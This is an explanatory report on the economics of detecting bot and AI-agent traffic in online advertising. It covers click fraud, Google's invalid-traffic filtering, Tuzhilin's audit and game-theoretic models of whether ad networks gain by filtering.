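# Who has an incentive to detect AI agent traffic when intermediaries profit from it

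## How the web pays for visits and who can tell people from machines

Advertising pays for much of the web. Companies buy ad space on other people's websites, and the price usually depends on how often the ad appears, how often someone clicks it, or how often a click leads to a sale. Bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically, can raise all of these counts, and a bot that opens a page can trigger the same payment as a person. More recently, AI agents have started visiting websites too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing, comparing or buying, by choosing its own steps.

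Intermediaries sit between the company that pays and the website, and take a fee or a share of each transaction. They are often well placed to notice that a visitor is a machine, but they also often earn from the visit if nobody notices. How hard they look depends on what they gain or lose by looking, which depends on how the money moves.

### One ad view, step by step

A shoe company that wants its ads on news sites, for example, gives a budget to a buying platform (demand-side platform, or DSP), software that bids for ad space on behalf of advertisers. When a visitor opens an article, the news site (the publisher) offers the empty space through a selling platform (supply-side platform, or SSP), which describes the space and the visitor in a short message called a bid request. An exchange runs an auction among the buying platforms, the winner's ad loads, and the count of views goes up by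 one, all in a fraction of a second. One company often runs both the exchange and the selling platform, so their fees tend to appear as a single charge.

The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, is based on advertisers' own transaction records. From July to September 2025, the average dollar went as follows.

| Recipient | Cents of the advertiser's dollar |
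|---|---|
| Buying platform, fee | 6.0 |
| Buying platform, data for targeting | 2.7 |
| Buying platform, other charges | 2.3 |
| Selling platform | 12.8 |
| Publisher | 76.2 |

The split leaves out agency fees and the cost of serving the ad. It is also based on only 21 advertisers, who spent about four fifths of their money through private deals, so the split may be quite different for a small firm buying on the open market. The intermediaries' share has since risen from 23.8% to 27.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026).

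Some companies collect fees at more than one step. In *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, Taylor (2023), a vice president at Google, describes how Google does this. AdSense is Google's ad network, an intermediary that sells ad space on many websites and shares the revenue with them. When an advertiser spends a dollar there through Google Ads, Google's buying tool, Google Ads keeps 15 cents on average. The publisher receives 80% of the remaining 85 cents, or 68 cents, which leaves Google with 32 cents in total.

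Google also owns a large exchange. In 2025, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized parts of this market. Her reasoning partly concerned the exchange's 20% fee, which Google maintained while rivals cut theirs, according to excerpts published by Tech Policy Press. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell the exchange. The court refused in September 2026 and ordered Google to change its conduct instead (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). Google therefore still collects fees on both the buying and the selling side.

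### What a machine visit is worth, and to whom

The value of a machine visit depends on what the advertiser pays for. *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), a book chapter by Google's ad traffic quality team, describes three pricing methods and the abuse that goes with each.

When advertisers pay per thousand views (CPM, cost per mille), a machine only has to load the page to trigger payment. The ANA's advertisers paid $8.10 per thousand views on average in that quarter of 2025, so one view cost less than a cent and nobody would examine it by hand. But 100,000 machine views at that price cost the advertiser $810, and everyone else in the chain gains. On the split above, about $617 goes to the publisher, $104 to the selling platform and $49 to the buying platform in basic fees.

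Under payment per click (CPC), the advertiser pays nothing when a machine loads the page and leaves without clicking. The visit can still lower the ad's ranking, because ad networks rank ads partly by how often people click on them, and views without clicks reduce that rate. If the machine clicks, the advertiser pays, and the ad network and the publisher share the money.

Under payment per action (CPA), the advertiser pays for a sale, a completed form or a download. Faking a purchase is more expensive than faking the download of a free trial, and Daswani and colleagues warn that CPA may be as open to abuse as payment per click when the action is cheap to produce. If an AI agent buys shoes that its user wanted, the shop owes a commission but has made a sale.

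An intermediary's interests also change when it buys ad space by one method and sells it by another. Google explained in a 2020 post, *How our display buying platforms share revenue with publishers*, that most advertisers who buy display ads through Google Ads pay only when a user clicks or takes some other action, while Google always pays the publisher for the space. Google therefore loses money on a machine that views an ad without clicking and earns money on one that clicks, so it has a direct reason to screen out the first and a much weaker one to screen out the second. Publishers' interests have changed too. Taylor announced that AdSense would switch from paying publishers mainly per click to paying them per view, so a machine no longer has to click for an AdSense publisher to earn from it.

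### Bots, agents and invalid traffic

Many bots are useful and declared. Search engines, for example, depend on crawlers, bots that read pages to index them. A declared bot identifies itself as a program when it requests a page, normally in the user agent, a line of text that names the browser or program making the request. Other bots send an ordinary browser's user agent and imitate human behaviour.

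AI agents make it harder to tell people from machines. Some run on servers in data centres, as crawlers do. Others work inside an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can click, type and buy for the user. If that browser runs on the user's laptop, its requests can come from a home IP address and carry the user's cookies, and the person and the agent may take turns within one visit.

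The advertising industry sorts traffic by whether it should count, which is a separate question from whether a human was there. Invalid traffic (IVT) means visits, views or clicks that should not count in ad measurement, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), the work of a US body that accredits audience measurement, divides it by how hard it is to find:

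- **General invalid traffic (GIVT)** is what measurement companies can find with lists or simple parameters. Known crawlers belong here, and so do visits from data-centre addresses that consistently produce invalid traffic.
- **Sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT)** gets past lists and simple parameters, and finding it takes deeper analysis. Examples are hijacked home computers, bots that pose as people, and sites that pass themselves off as better-known ones.

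Humans can produce invalid traffic too. The Council classifies traffic from organized groups of people paid to click on ads as SIVT. It does not treat every visit from a data centre as invalid, since some people browse through remote machines.

AI agents are harder to classify. Google's *About invalid traffic*, a help page for advertisers, defines invalid traffic as traffic that "doesn't represent genuine interest in your business". Its first example is bots and automated software that mimic human browsing. An agent that compares running shoes for someone about to buy a pair would seem to fit the example, because it is automated software, but not the definition, because the shopper's interest is genuine.

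### Why detection is a judgement

Detecting a declared bot is nearly trivial if the company doing the checking receives the right data. A page request carries a user agent and an IP address, which shows the network the request came from. The publisher sees both, but companies further along the chain see only what others forward to them. AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a trade-press article of March 2025, notes that the technical standard for bid requests recommends including the user agent but does not necessarily require it. A buying platform may also fail to pass the user agent on to a verification vendor, a company paid to check whether ads appeared to people, in view and in suitable places.

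The checker has to infer everything else. Daswani and colleagues say that an ad network can use hundreds or thousands of signals and still never be certain that a click was fraudulent, because intent exists only in the mind of whoever clicked or wrote the software. Microsoft's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* also acknowledges that the company is unlikely to find all invalid clicks. Single signals can mislead badly. Ten clicks on one ad from one IP address might come from a bot or from ten students, since a university can put thousands of devices behind a single address.

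A detection system therefore gives each visit something like a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a visit counts as invalid. A false positive is a real person, or another valid visit, wrongly classed as invalid. A false negative is an invalid visit that the system lets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has a million visits, 100,000 of them by unwanted machines and the rest by people. A lenient threshold catches 60% of the machines (60,000) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the people (900). A strict one catches 90% of the machines (90,000) but flags 3% of the people (27,000), so it finds 30,000 more machines and wrongly flags 26,100 more people. If only 10,000 of the million visits came from machines, the strict threshold would flag 9,000 machines and 29,700 people, so most of the visits it flagged would be genuine. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of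 error but increases the other, so the checker needs better signals to reduce both.

Who suffers from a false positive depends on when the exclusion happens. In pre-bid filtering, a platform declines to bid for or serve an ad because the visitor looks like a machine, so the publisher loses the sale and the advertiser loses a possible customer. In post-serve filtering, the ad appears and a company later removes the view from the counts. Google mostly handles clicks this way. Daswani and colleagues explain that a suspect click still leads to the advertiser's site, so the fraudster learns nothing and a wrongly suspected person can still buy. The advertiser gets that visitor for free, and the publisher loses the revenue. If a website blocks the visitor outright, the user also loses access to the site.

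False negatives are harder to see, even in the industry's statistics. The ANA put invalid traffic at 0.1% of spending in the second quarter of 2026. The benchmark takes its quality data from verification vendors, so the figure covers only the machines those vendors recognized, and any they missed are counted as people.

### When an intermediary gains from looking

A simple condition helps to compare cases. It is this text's own and leaves out a good deal, such as competition between ad networks, which formal economic models treat more carefully. For each dollar of ad spending on machine traffic that an intermediary catches and declines to charge for, let

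- *f* be the fee it loses,
- *r* be what it gains in customers kept and penalties avoided,
- *h* be what everyone together gains, before the cost of detection.

The intermediary gains *r* − *f* per dollar caught. If *r* ≤ *f*, it has no reason to detect anything, even if detection costs nothing. If *h* is positive and greater than *r* − *f*, it detects too little, because it will spend only up to *r* − *f* per dollar caught, while spending up to *h* would be worthwhile for everyone taken together.

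On Google's exchange, the fee *f* is 0.20. If few customers would notice the machines, *r* might be 0.05. The intermediary then loses 15 cents for each dollar of machine traffic it catches, so it earns more by not detecting them. If customers are watchful and *r* is 0.30, it gains 10 cents per dollar caught and will pay for any detection method that costs less than that. But if *h* is 0.40 in this second case, even an honest intermediary has no financial reason to use methods that cost between 10 and 40 cents per dollar caught, although all of them would be worth having.

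The fee can overstate *f*. Google says that when it identifies an invalid click before the end of the month, it returns the money to the advertiser's budget and tries to spend it on valid traffic. If it succeeds, Google still earns its fee and *f* is close to zero. When it finds the click after billing, it issues a credit "when appropriate and possible", and is more likely to lose its fee. For machines that view but do not click, Google pays the publisher and charges no one, so *f* is negative.

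The size of *r* is more contested. Daswani and colleagues argue that an ad network with less click fraud can command higher prices per click, which would make *r* large. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound if advertisers can tell a clean network from a dirty one. That is difficult because Google will not disclose which clicks it marked as invalid, saying that fraudsters would learn to avoid its filters. That is a good reason, but the secrecy still weakens the pressure customers can apply, and outside audits restore only part of that pressure.

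*h* is usually smaller than the advertiser's loss. When an advertiser spends a dollar on machine views, most of that dollar goes to a publisher and several intermediaries, so returning it would only transfer money. Society loses the part that is wasted, which includes the computers and labour used to fake visits, the ads that never reached anyone who might have wanted them, and the work that honest publishers don't produce because they earn less. If 60 cents of the dollar merely changed hands and 40 cents was wasted, *h* would be 0.40. It would be higher if a criminal's takings were not counted as a gain to anybody.

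Filters can also exclude too much traffic. With *r* still at 0.30 and *f* at 0.20, a stricter filter might turn away enough real visitors to cost publishers and users 35 cents for every dollar of machine traffic it catches. That would lower *h* from 0.40 to 0.05. Ignoring the small fees it loses on those visitors, the intermediary would still pay up to 10 cents for a filter worth 5 cents to everyone combined. If the filter also turned away AI agents that were about to buy something for their users, *h* could become negative.

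### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a search engine in 2006 and to a shopping agent in 2026.

1. **Who earns money from each visit?** The answer gives *f*, and it can differ for views, clicks and sales.
2. **Who can detect the machine?** This depends on who receives the IP address, the user agent and enough other traffic to compare them with.
3. **Who bears the loss?** It may be the advertiser, an honest publisher or the intermediary itself, and a wrongly excluded person can lose too.
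4. **Who chooses and pays the checker?** A verification vendor that charges per thousand ads collects its fee on the machine views as well.
5. **What happens after detection?** The intermediary may block the visit, refund the advertiser, drop the publisher, or record the finding and charge anyway.

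## Click fraud in search advertising: the seller as its own checker

Google started charging search advertisers per click in February 2002. In March 2003 it opened AdSense to place its ads on other people's websites. In both programmes Google ran the auction, counted the clicks, decided which ones were invalid and sent the bill. Wilbur and Zhu's *Click Fraud*, an early economic study of the problem, reports that by 2006 search advertising was bringing in more than $7 billion a year, 43% of all online advertising revenue.

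### Who clicked, and why

Wilbur and Zhu describe two main kinds of click fraud. In inflationary click fraud, a website owner clicks the ads on their own site, or has a program do it, and collects a share of what the advertiser pays. In competitive click fraud, a company clicks a rival's ads to use up the rival's budget.

Competitive fraud works because search advertisers set a daily spending limit. *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (2006), by Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, gives the example of an accounting firm that bids up to $10 a click on the search "tax return" and limits its spending to $100 a day. If each click costs the full $10, ten clicks from a competitor use up the day's budget. The firm's ad then disappears, the competitor's ad moves up, and the competitor may even pay less per click because it faces one fewer bidder.

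In a 2006 *Advertising Age* survey that Wilbur and Zhu cite, 42% of search advertising agencies said they had been victims of click fraud. Asked what type they had experienced, 78% named inflationary click fraud and 53% named competitive click fraud. These figures reflect what the agencies believed, and 38% did not know whether they had been victims. Tuzhilin, who saw Google's internal data, found that invalid clicks were a larger share of the total on AdSense than on search ads. Most of the invalid AdSense clicks came from small self-service publishers such as bloggers.

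Google earned money from both kinds. It shared the price of a click with the partner on partner sites but kept the full price on its own search page. The fee lost per dollar caught (*f* in the previous section) was therefore close to 1 on Google's own pages, unless the advertiser spent the money on other clicks instead.

### "Let it happen"

George Reyes, then Google's chief financial officer, wanted something done about click fraud very quickly because "potentially, it threatens our business model". Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, sounded calmer in 2006, when he said, "There is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." He argued that advertisers would eventually notice the bad clicks and bid less, so the system would correct itself.

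Some people took Schmidt's remarks at Stanford University about the economics of click fraud to mean that Google hardly needed to detect it. Shuman Ghosemajumder, a Google product manager, replied on the company's blog that the quotation was cut short. Schmidt had gone on to say that Google did try to detect and remove click fraud, because it was bad and because it hurt advertisers before they noticed it.

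The full answer is much easier to defend than the excerpt. The economic argument is also sound within limits. Wilbur and Zhu's model supports it when advertisers know the fraud rate, but they usually don't, and lower bids across the market do little to help a firm that suffers far more fraud than average.

Lane's Gifts, an Arkansas shop, led a class action accusing Google of charging advertisers for invalid clicks. Google settled in July 2006 for $90 million. That sum covered lawyers' fees and credits towards more Google advertising, so it cost Google less than the same amount in cash.

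### What Tuzhilin saw at Google

Tuzhilin wrote his report because Google agreed, as part of the settlement, to let an independent expert examine its click filters. He says he was asked to judge whether Google's efforts were reasonable, but he does not say who chose him or who paid him. The only tie to the field he declares is earlier consulting for Click Forensics, a critic of the search engines, which sold click-fraud detection to advertisers.

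Tuzhilin visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen members of its Click Quality team, read internal documents and watched staff demonstrate their investigation tools. All of his evidence about the filters came from Google. He describes no test of his own, such as sending fake clicks to see which got through.

In the system Tuzhilin saw at Google, automatic filters checked each click soon after it happened, mostly against simple rules. Slower programs then looked for patterns over longer periods and passed suspicious cases to human investigators, who also handled complaints. Google had started in 2002 with three filters and added no more for about a year and a half. Tuzhilin judged that the problem was "under control" by the end of 2005.

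Google could not tell him how often the filters were wrong, because it had no sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid. The team said that an unbiased sample would be extremely difficult to collect. Tuzhilin thought it could be done, but accepted the decision not to try for the time being. He had to rely on indirect evidence:

- A recently added filter caught few clicks that the older ones had missed. Only 2% to 3% of its catch was new.
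- The slower checks found few invalid clicks compared with the automatic filters.
- Refunds after complaints were tiny next to the revenue Google gave up through filtering.
- Advertisers got nearly as many sales or sign-ups per dollar on partner sites as on Google's own search page.

The first two findings would look the same if all of Google's methods shared a blind spot. The fourth is better evidence, because sales are harder to fake than clicks. However, Google also automatically lowered the price of clicks when certain invalid patterns appeared, which could keep sales per dollar up without removing any fake clicks. Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence was not conclusive enough to satisfy him as a scientist. He still concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, which is a weaker claim than that the filters caught most of the fraud.

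### The double click

Tuzhilin also asked whether Google was lenient about invalid clicks to protect its revenue. He concluded that engineers set the filters' thresholds without input from the finance department or the business units, with two exceptions. One was a request to re-examine a blocked IP address that belonged to an important customer, and the other concerned the double click.

Many people double-click on links out of habit. The advertiser learns nothing new about the person's interest from the second click, which comes a fraction of a second after the first and can be detected with a simple rule. Google charged for the second click until March 2005, though it already discarded any after that. Managers discussed the financial consequences before changing the policy, because the change would noticeably reduce revenue. Tuzhilin could not see why Google had taken so long to make it.

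He argued that refunding invalid clicks made business sense anyway, since the revenue at stake was insignificant compared with what Google would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. In the previous section's terms, *r* was much larger than *f*. That may well have been true, but it doesn't explain why Google charged for double clicks for three years. One plausible reason is that few advertisers could see what they were paying for, and the threat of losing customers only deters charges that customers notice.

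### The fundamental problem

Tuzhilin explained why advertisers could not check their bills. He called this the fundamental problem of pay-per-click advertising.

No definition of an invalid click can be turned into a complete test, because software cannot detect intent. Someone who clicks an ad twice in ten seconds may be comparing prices or trying to cost the advertiser money. A search engine therefore has to use working rules, such as treating a second click within one second as invalid.

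Second, the search engine can't publish those rules. A fraudster who knew that the limit was one second would wait a little longer. But if the rules stay secret, an honest advertiser can't verify a charge or properly dispute it. Any explanation detailed enough to help that advertiser would also help a fraudster, and the search engine can't tell which of them is asking.

Tuzhilin saw two partial solutions. Search engines could earn advertisers' trust over time, even though they profited from invalid clicks they failed to detect, or independent auditors could examine the advertisers' click records. Neither would settle what counts as an invalid click. An auditor working from an advertiser's records would also lack much of what Google knew about each visitor, and Google often could not see what the visitor did on the advertiser's site.

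### From 0.02% to 28%

With no agreed test for click fraud, the published figures varied widely. Google said in 2007 that the invalid clicks it had missed, and then credited after advertisers complained, came to less than 0.02% of all clicks. The Click Fraud Network, a group of advertisers, agencies and search providers, estimated that in the third quarter of that year 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines may have been fraudulent, as may 28.1% of those on content networks, which place ads on other websites.

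These figures measure different things. Google counted a click only if its filters missed it, an advertiser noticed and complained, and Google's investigators agreed with the complaint. Tuzhilin had used such refunds as a rough guide to what the filters missed, though he warned that the guide was far from perfect. He also reported that complaints had risen drastically since late 2004 while the number of refunds had hardly changed. He attributed this to better filters and ruled out a stricter refund policy because the investigators seemed careful and professional.

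The Network's estimate covered clicks that looked suspicious from outside, which could include clicks that Google had already filtered and never charged for. So even if the 16.2% figure was accurate, it would not have shown that advertisers overpaid by 16.2%. *How Big Is the Click Fraud Problem?* (Seltzer, 2006), a column in the trade publication eWeek, reports Google's objection to earlier outside estimates that monitoring companies counted page reloads as extra clicks. Google also criticized a study that surveyed people's impressions of click fraud without measuring any clicks. Seltzer thought Google shared too little data for outsiders to do better.

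Google and Click Forensics each had a commercial reason to favor its own figure. A low rate helped Google keep advertisers bidding and resist refund claims. Click Forensics, which ran the Click Fraud Network, sold monitoring to advertisers, who had more reason to buy it if fraud was common. Tuzhilin had dismissed all the rates published in the business press as guesswork, and his objection also applies to these two later figures. The true rate was very probably above 0.02%, because that count left out any fraud advertisers failed to notice, but how far above is unknown.

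### Measuring from outside

In 2012, *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks*, by Dave, Guha and Zhang, gave advertisers a better way to estimate the share of bad clicks, without any help from the ad network. The paper uses "click-spam" for paid clicks from visitors with no interest in the advertiser's site, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. Two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft Research during the project, and Microsoft's Bing was among the networks they measured.

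The method assumes that someone who wants to reach a website will put up with a small obstacle more often than someone who doesn't. It has four steps.

1. The advertiser runs a normal ad and sends most of the people who click it straight to its site.
2. It sends a random few through an extra page first, which makes them wait some seconds or click another link.
3. It counts the visitors on each route who do something that shows real interest, such as making a purchase. Dave and colleagues call them gold-standard users.
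4. It runs a second ad with the same targeting but nonsense text. Hardly anyone would click this one on purpose, so the clicks that still get past the extra page show how much spam the obstacle lets through.

The estimate is then

genuine share of clicks = (*b*₁ ÷ *n*₁) ÷ (*b*₂ ÷ *n*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of clicks that go straight to the site and *b*₁ the number of buyers among them. On the other route, *b*₂ is the number of buyers who came through the extra page, and *n*₂ is everyone who came through it minus the spam estimated from the nonsense ad.

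Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 clicks go straight to the site and 60 of them lead to a purchase, a rate of 6%. Another 600 visitors come through the extra page. The nonsense ad, shown equally often, sends 100 visitors through that page, so about 500 of the 600 are genuine. If 50 of these buy something, genuine visitors buy at a rate of 10%. The direct rate of 6% is 60% of that, so about 60% of the direct clicks are genuine and 40% are spam.

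This only works if the extra page puts off a larger share of spam than of real customers, and if the people who get past it are as likely to buy as they were before. An AI agent that waited and then bought what its user wanted would count as genuine.

Dave and colleagues applied the method to ten ad networks, including Google, Bing, Facebook and the mobile network AdMob. They covered search ads and ads placed alongside other content, on mobile devices and computers. Click-spam was a serious problem, especially in mobile advertising, and they found seven ongoing attacks that major networks were not blocking. They also examined tens of thousands of clicks by hand. They found what they considered incontrovertible evidence of dubious behaviour for about half of the suspected search clicks and a third of the suspected mobile clicks. The evidence for the rest was circumstantial.

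The seven attacks are the most persuasive result because they don't depend on the statistics. They show that an outsider could find attacks the networks had missed or had not stopped. To make the estimates, an advertiser has to collect roughly 25 gold-standard users across the two routes, which can take a small business a long time. It also has to pay for the nonsense ad and annoy some real customers. The formula estimates the overall share of spam among arriving clicks but doesn't identify which clicks are spam. Because networks don't disclose which clicks they charged for, the advertiser can't tell from this estimate how much of its bill was wrong.

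Ad networks and advertisers could learn more by pooling their data. Dave and colleagues describe the network's view as broad but shallow and the advertiser's as narrow but deep. For example, they found botnets that clicked an ad but never loaded the advertiser's page, which only the advertiser could notice. But an advertiser might exaggerate fraud to get a discount, and a network that shared users' histories might be liable for breaching their privacy.

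### What an advertiser can check in 2026

Google has gradually told advertisers more about invalid clicks. In March 2006 it began clearly labeling refunds for them on bills, where they had previously appeared as "Service Adjustments" (Google, *Invalid click credits*, 2006). The latest addition, from November 2026, is an overview card in Google Ads. *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026), a post by a Google vice president, says that advertisers can now see both how much filtering has saved them and the credits they have received. The help text quoted in *Google Ads Invalid Traffic (IVT) Overview Card* (Schwartz, 2026) calls the card a "high-level summary". *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the savings as estimates.

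An advertiser can compare the credits on the card with its invoices. It can also trace some of the credits to particular campaigns in a separate report. According to PPC Land's *Google Ads documents invalid activity credit report for the first time* (2026), Google first documented that report in May 2026, and it covers search campaigns and the automated type called Performance Max. Outsiders with access to enough accounts can compare parts of Google's business. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) covers Mike Ryan's analysis of more than 550 million e-commerce clicks from the last quarter of 2025. Ryan found the highest share of invalid clicks on Google's display network and the most fraudulent ones on its search partners' sites. But he relied on Google's own classification, so the comparison leaves out any invalid clicks Google failed to detect.

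The savings figure is harder to interpret because Google tries to spend the recovered money on other clicks. An advertiser may "save" $500 and still receive the same bill.

Google's claims about progress are even harder to check. *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) reports a 40% reduction in invalid traffic from "deceptive or disruptive ad serving practices", which Google attributes to new defences built on large language models. The figure comes from internal Google data from December 2023 to October 2024, and the post doesn't give the size of this category. If it made up 5% of all invalid traffic, a 40% cut would reduce the total by 2%. Sharma's post reports that Google has cut advertisers' exposure to invalid leads, such as forms filled in with fake contact details, by an average of 30% so far in 2026, but it doesn't give a starting figure either.

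Google tells advertisers on its help page that a rise in the invalid clicks shown in their reports means its defences are protecting their budget. But reported invalid clicks can rise because the filters have improved or because there is more fraud, and they can fall because there is less fraud or because the filters are missing more of it. Advertisers can't tell which has happened without an independent estimate of the missed clicks.

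An advertiser who suspects a problem can ask Google to investigate the previous 60 days. Google requests server logs, IP addresses and the identifier attached to each suspicious click, and reports any credits by email after several business days. Even then, it does not disclose its verdicts on individual clicks, and it will not compare its records click by click with those of an outside detection company. It gives the same reason that Tuzhilin accepted in 2006.

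## Economic models of whether an ad network will filter fraud

Schmidt expected advertisers to make up for click fraud by bidding less, while Tuzhilin thought Google wouldn't tolerate it because it would lose too much trust. Both arguments depend on how advertisers respond to fraud that they may not be able to see. Economists and computer scientists have since modeled these arguments formally, reducing the market to a few bidders, publishers and ad networks and calculating what each would do to earn the most. In some models a network gains by filtering as hard as it can, while in others it can gain by letting some fake clicks through.

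### One ad slot and two bidders

In Wilbur and Zhu's model, a search engine with no competitors sells a single ad slot beside one search term for a fixed period, such as a month. Two advertisers want the slot.

1. Each advertiser bids a price per click.
2. The higher bidder wins the slot and pays the lower bidder's price for every click. This is a second-price auction.
3. The winner sets a cap on the number of clicks it will pay for, which works like a budget.
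4. If the clicks reach the cap, the winner drops out and the other advertiser gets the slot for the rest of the month. It pays the next bid below its own, which the model sets at zero.

In a second-price auction, advertisers do best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to them, because their own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose the slot is worth *V* to an advertiser over the month and *n* real customers click. Without fraud, the advertiser bids *V* ÷ *n*. If both advertisers know that *m* fake clicks will arrive as well, the same value has to cover more clicks, and the bid falls to *V* ÷ (*n* + *m*). The winner pays the loser's bid on every click, so the search engine collects

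(*n* + *m*) × *V* ÷ (*n* + *m*) = *V*

where *V* is the value of the slot to the loser. The number of fake clicks cancels out.

For example, 800 real clicks at $1.00 bring the search engine $800. If there are also 200 fake clicks, bids fall by 20% to $0.80, and the 1,000 clicks still bring in $800. This is Schmidt's "perfect economic solution", and under these assumptions he was right that advertisers lose nothing, because they pay the same total for the same customers.

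Someone still loses money, because $160 of the $800 now pays for fake clicks. If a publisher faked them and receives a 68% share, as AdSense publishers do on ads bought through Google Ads, that publisher makes about $109. If the 800 real clicks all came from honest publishers' sites, those publishers' income falls from $544 to $435, and they bear the whole loss. If the real clicks came from the search engine's own results page, the search engine loses the $109 itself. Wilbur and Zhu similarly note that the search engine's profit may fall even though its revenue doesn't. The search engine therefore has some reason to filter publishers' fake clicks even when everyone knows about them.

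When a winner knows how many fake clicks to expect, it sets its cap high enough to keep the slot all month, so competitors also have no motive to click on its ads.

### When nobody knows how many clicks are fake

Advertisers rarely know the fraud rate in advance, and Wilbur and Zhu's results change when the rate is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four months in five have no fake clicks, and the fifth has 800 fake clicks alongside the 800 real ones. Advertisers know these odds but not which kind of month they are in.

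In a hypothetical ad auction, two advertisers each value a real click at $1.00, and the winner caps its spending at 800 clicks a month. In a clean month, the winner gets all 800 customers. In a bad month, half its clicks are fake, so it reaches its cap with only 400 customers, and the other advertiser gets the remaining 400 for free. If one month in five is bad, the winner gets an average of $720 worth of customers a month and the loser gets $80 worth. Winning is therefore worth only $640 more than losing, so both advertisers bid $0.80 per click. Removing the fraud would raise the search engine's monthly revenue by $160, from $640 to $800.

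Now suppose one advertiser values a real click at $3.00 and the other still values it at $1.00. The first sets no cap, because even in a bad month its average click is worth $1.50, more than it pays. The weaker bidder can no longer hope for free clicks, so it bids what a click would be worth to it if it won and capped its spending at 800 clicks. That is $720 ÷ 800, or $0.90. The winner pays $0.90 for each of the 960 clicks in an average month, so the search engine collects $864, $64 more than it would earn without fraud. The extra comes out of the winner's profit.

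Wilbur and Zhu expect close bidding on generic search terms, such as "hotel", and lopsided bidding on branded ones, such as the name of a hotel chain. They cite one chain's campaign in which a reservation cost $2.76 through branded terms and $61.71 through generic ones, which roughly indicates how much more an advertiser can earn from searches for its own name. A search engine that cared only about profit might filter fraud more strictly on generic terms than on branded ones, but Wilbur and Zhu had no data showing that any search engine did this.

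When competitors also click on each other's ads, the search engine's revenue may rise or fall, because the winner can't guard against both kinds of fraud. A low cap protects the winner from paying for a publisher's fake clicks but makes it easier for a competitor to force the winner out. If competitors could click at no cost, they would do so without limit, and bids would drop to zero. Even a search engine interested only in profit therefore needs enough filtering to make fraud costly.

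Wilbur and Zhu also report that known fraud can raise revenue when the search engine ranks ads by bid multiplied by clicks. This result is less reliable, because the formula in their working paper lets revenue grow without limit as fake clicks increase, even though the number of real customers stays the same. The formula seems to count fake clicks as worth as much to advertisers as real ones.

They suggest that the industry create a neutral third party to check search engines' filters in confidence, much as Nielsen measures television audiences and the Audit Bureau of Circulations verifies newspaper sales. An auditor could find out whether a search engine filters some auctions less strictly than others. An honest search engine would also benefit, because it currently cannot prove that it filters all auctions equally strictly.

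Wilbur and Zhu think competition between search engines would not have the same effect. A search engine still couldn't reveal enough about its filters to convince advertisers that they work. Advertisers also tend to buy from every search engine where clicks are profitable, so one with lax filters may get lower bids but will probably keep its customers.

### Models in which the network gains by filtering

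Mungamuru and Weis (2008) concluded in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* that ad networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. In their model of publishers, advertisers and ad networks, a network with a better filter gains an advantage over its competitors. The programme for Weis's talk of the same title lists Google as the speaker's employer, and Weis also co-wrote the Google ad traffic quality team's chapter, which made a similar case.

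The advantage depends on customers noticing the better filter and responding to it. Dritsoula and Musacchio also point out in *A Game of Clicks* that Mungamuru and Weis worked out only a single round of best responses. They did not look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no network would want to change given the others' choices.

Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008) reach a similar conclusion through publishers' behaviour in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*. A search engine wants its partner publishers to generate clicks honestly, but paying for invalid clicks weakens their incentive to do so. Asdemir and colleagues find that this deters the search engine from undercounting invalid clicks, and that better filtering benefits search engines, publishers and advertisers. The deterrent depends on publishers responding to how well the filter separates honest clicks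 from fake ones.

Dritsoula and Musacchio looked for an equilibrium in a model where two ad networks compete for publishers. Each network chooses what share of its revenue to pay publishers and how aggressively to filter clicks. A more aggressive filter catches more fake clicks but also rejects more real ones. Advertisers then adjust their bids to the quality of the clicks they pay for.

In the $800 example, suppose a filter rejects half of the 200 fake clicks and a quarter of the 800 real ones. The network then charges for 700 clicks, of which 600 are real. Rejected clicks still reach the advertisers' sites, so advertisers get all 800 real visitors and are willing to pay $800 in total, or about $1.14 per charged click. Before the network takes its share, honest publishers' clicks now bring in $686 instead of $640, and bad publishers' clicks bring in $114 instead of $160. Filtering therefore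 helps honest publishers without costing the network anything.

In equilibrium, both networks therefore tighten their filters as far as they can, which is absurd if taken literally. With the filter in this example, a network that rejected 99% of real clicks would charge for about nine clicks at roughly $89 each, and a small publisher's income for the month would depend on whether a single click passed the filter. The model leaves out this kind of risk, so it is better evidence that competition can favour filtering than that networks will filter to extremes. Once neither network can filter more strictly, they compete on the share they pay publishers, and the one with the worse filter has to offer more.

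The result also doesn't hold if advertisers can't tell that the filter has improved. If they keep bidding $0.80, the network collects $560 for its 700 clicks instead of $800, so improving the filter reduces its revenue by 30%.

### How well advertisers can judge what they buy

Wilbur later questioned whether most advertisers can respond as these models require. Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' spending does not reveal what the ads are worth to them, because they often don't know what advertising opportunities are available and measuring how many sales an ad caused is hard. The people who make the decisions may also have different incentives from the company that pays. The American Marketing Association's *What Policymakers Need to Know About Digital Advertising* (2020) likewise warns that uncertainty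 about what ads achieve can distort bids and budgets, and that advertisers' agencies have interests of their own.

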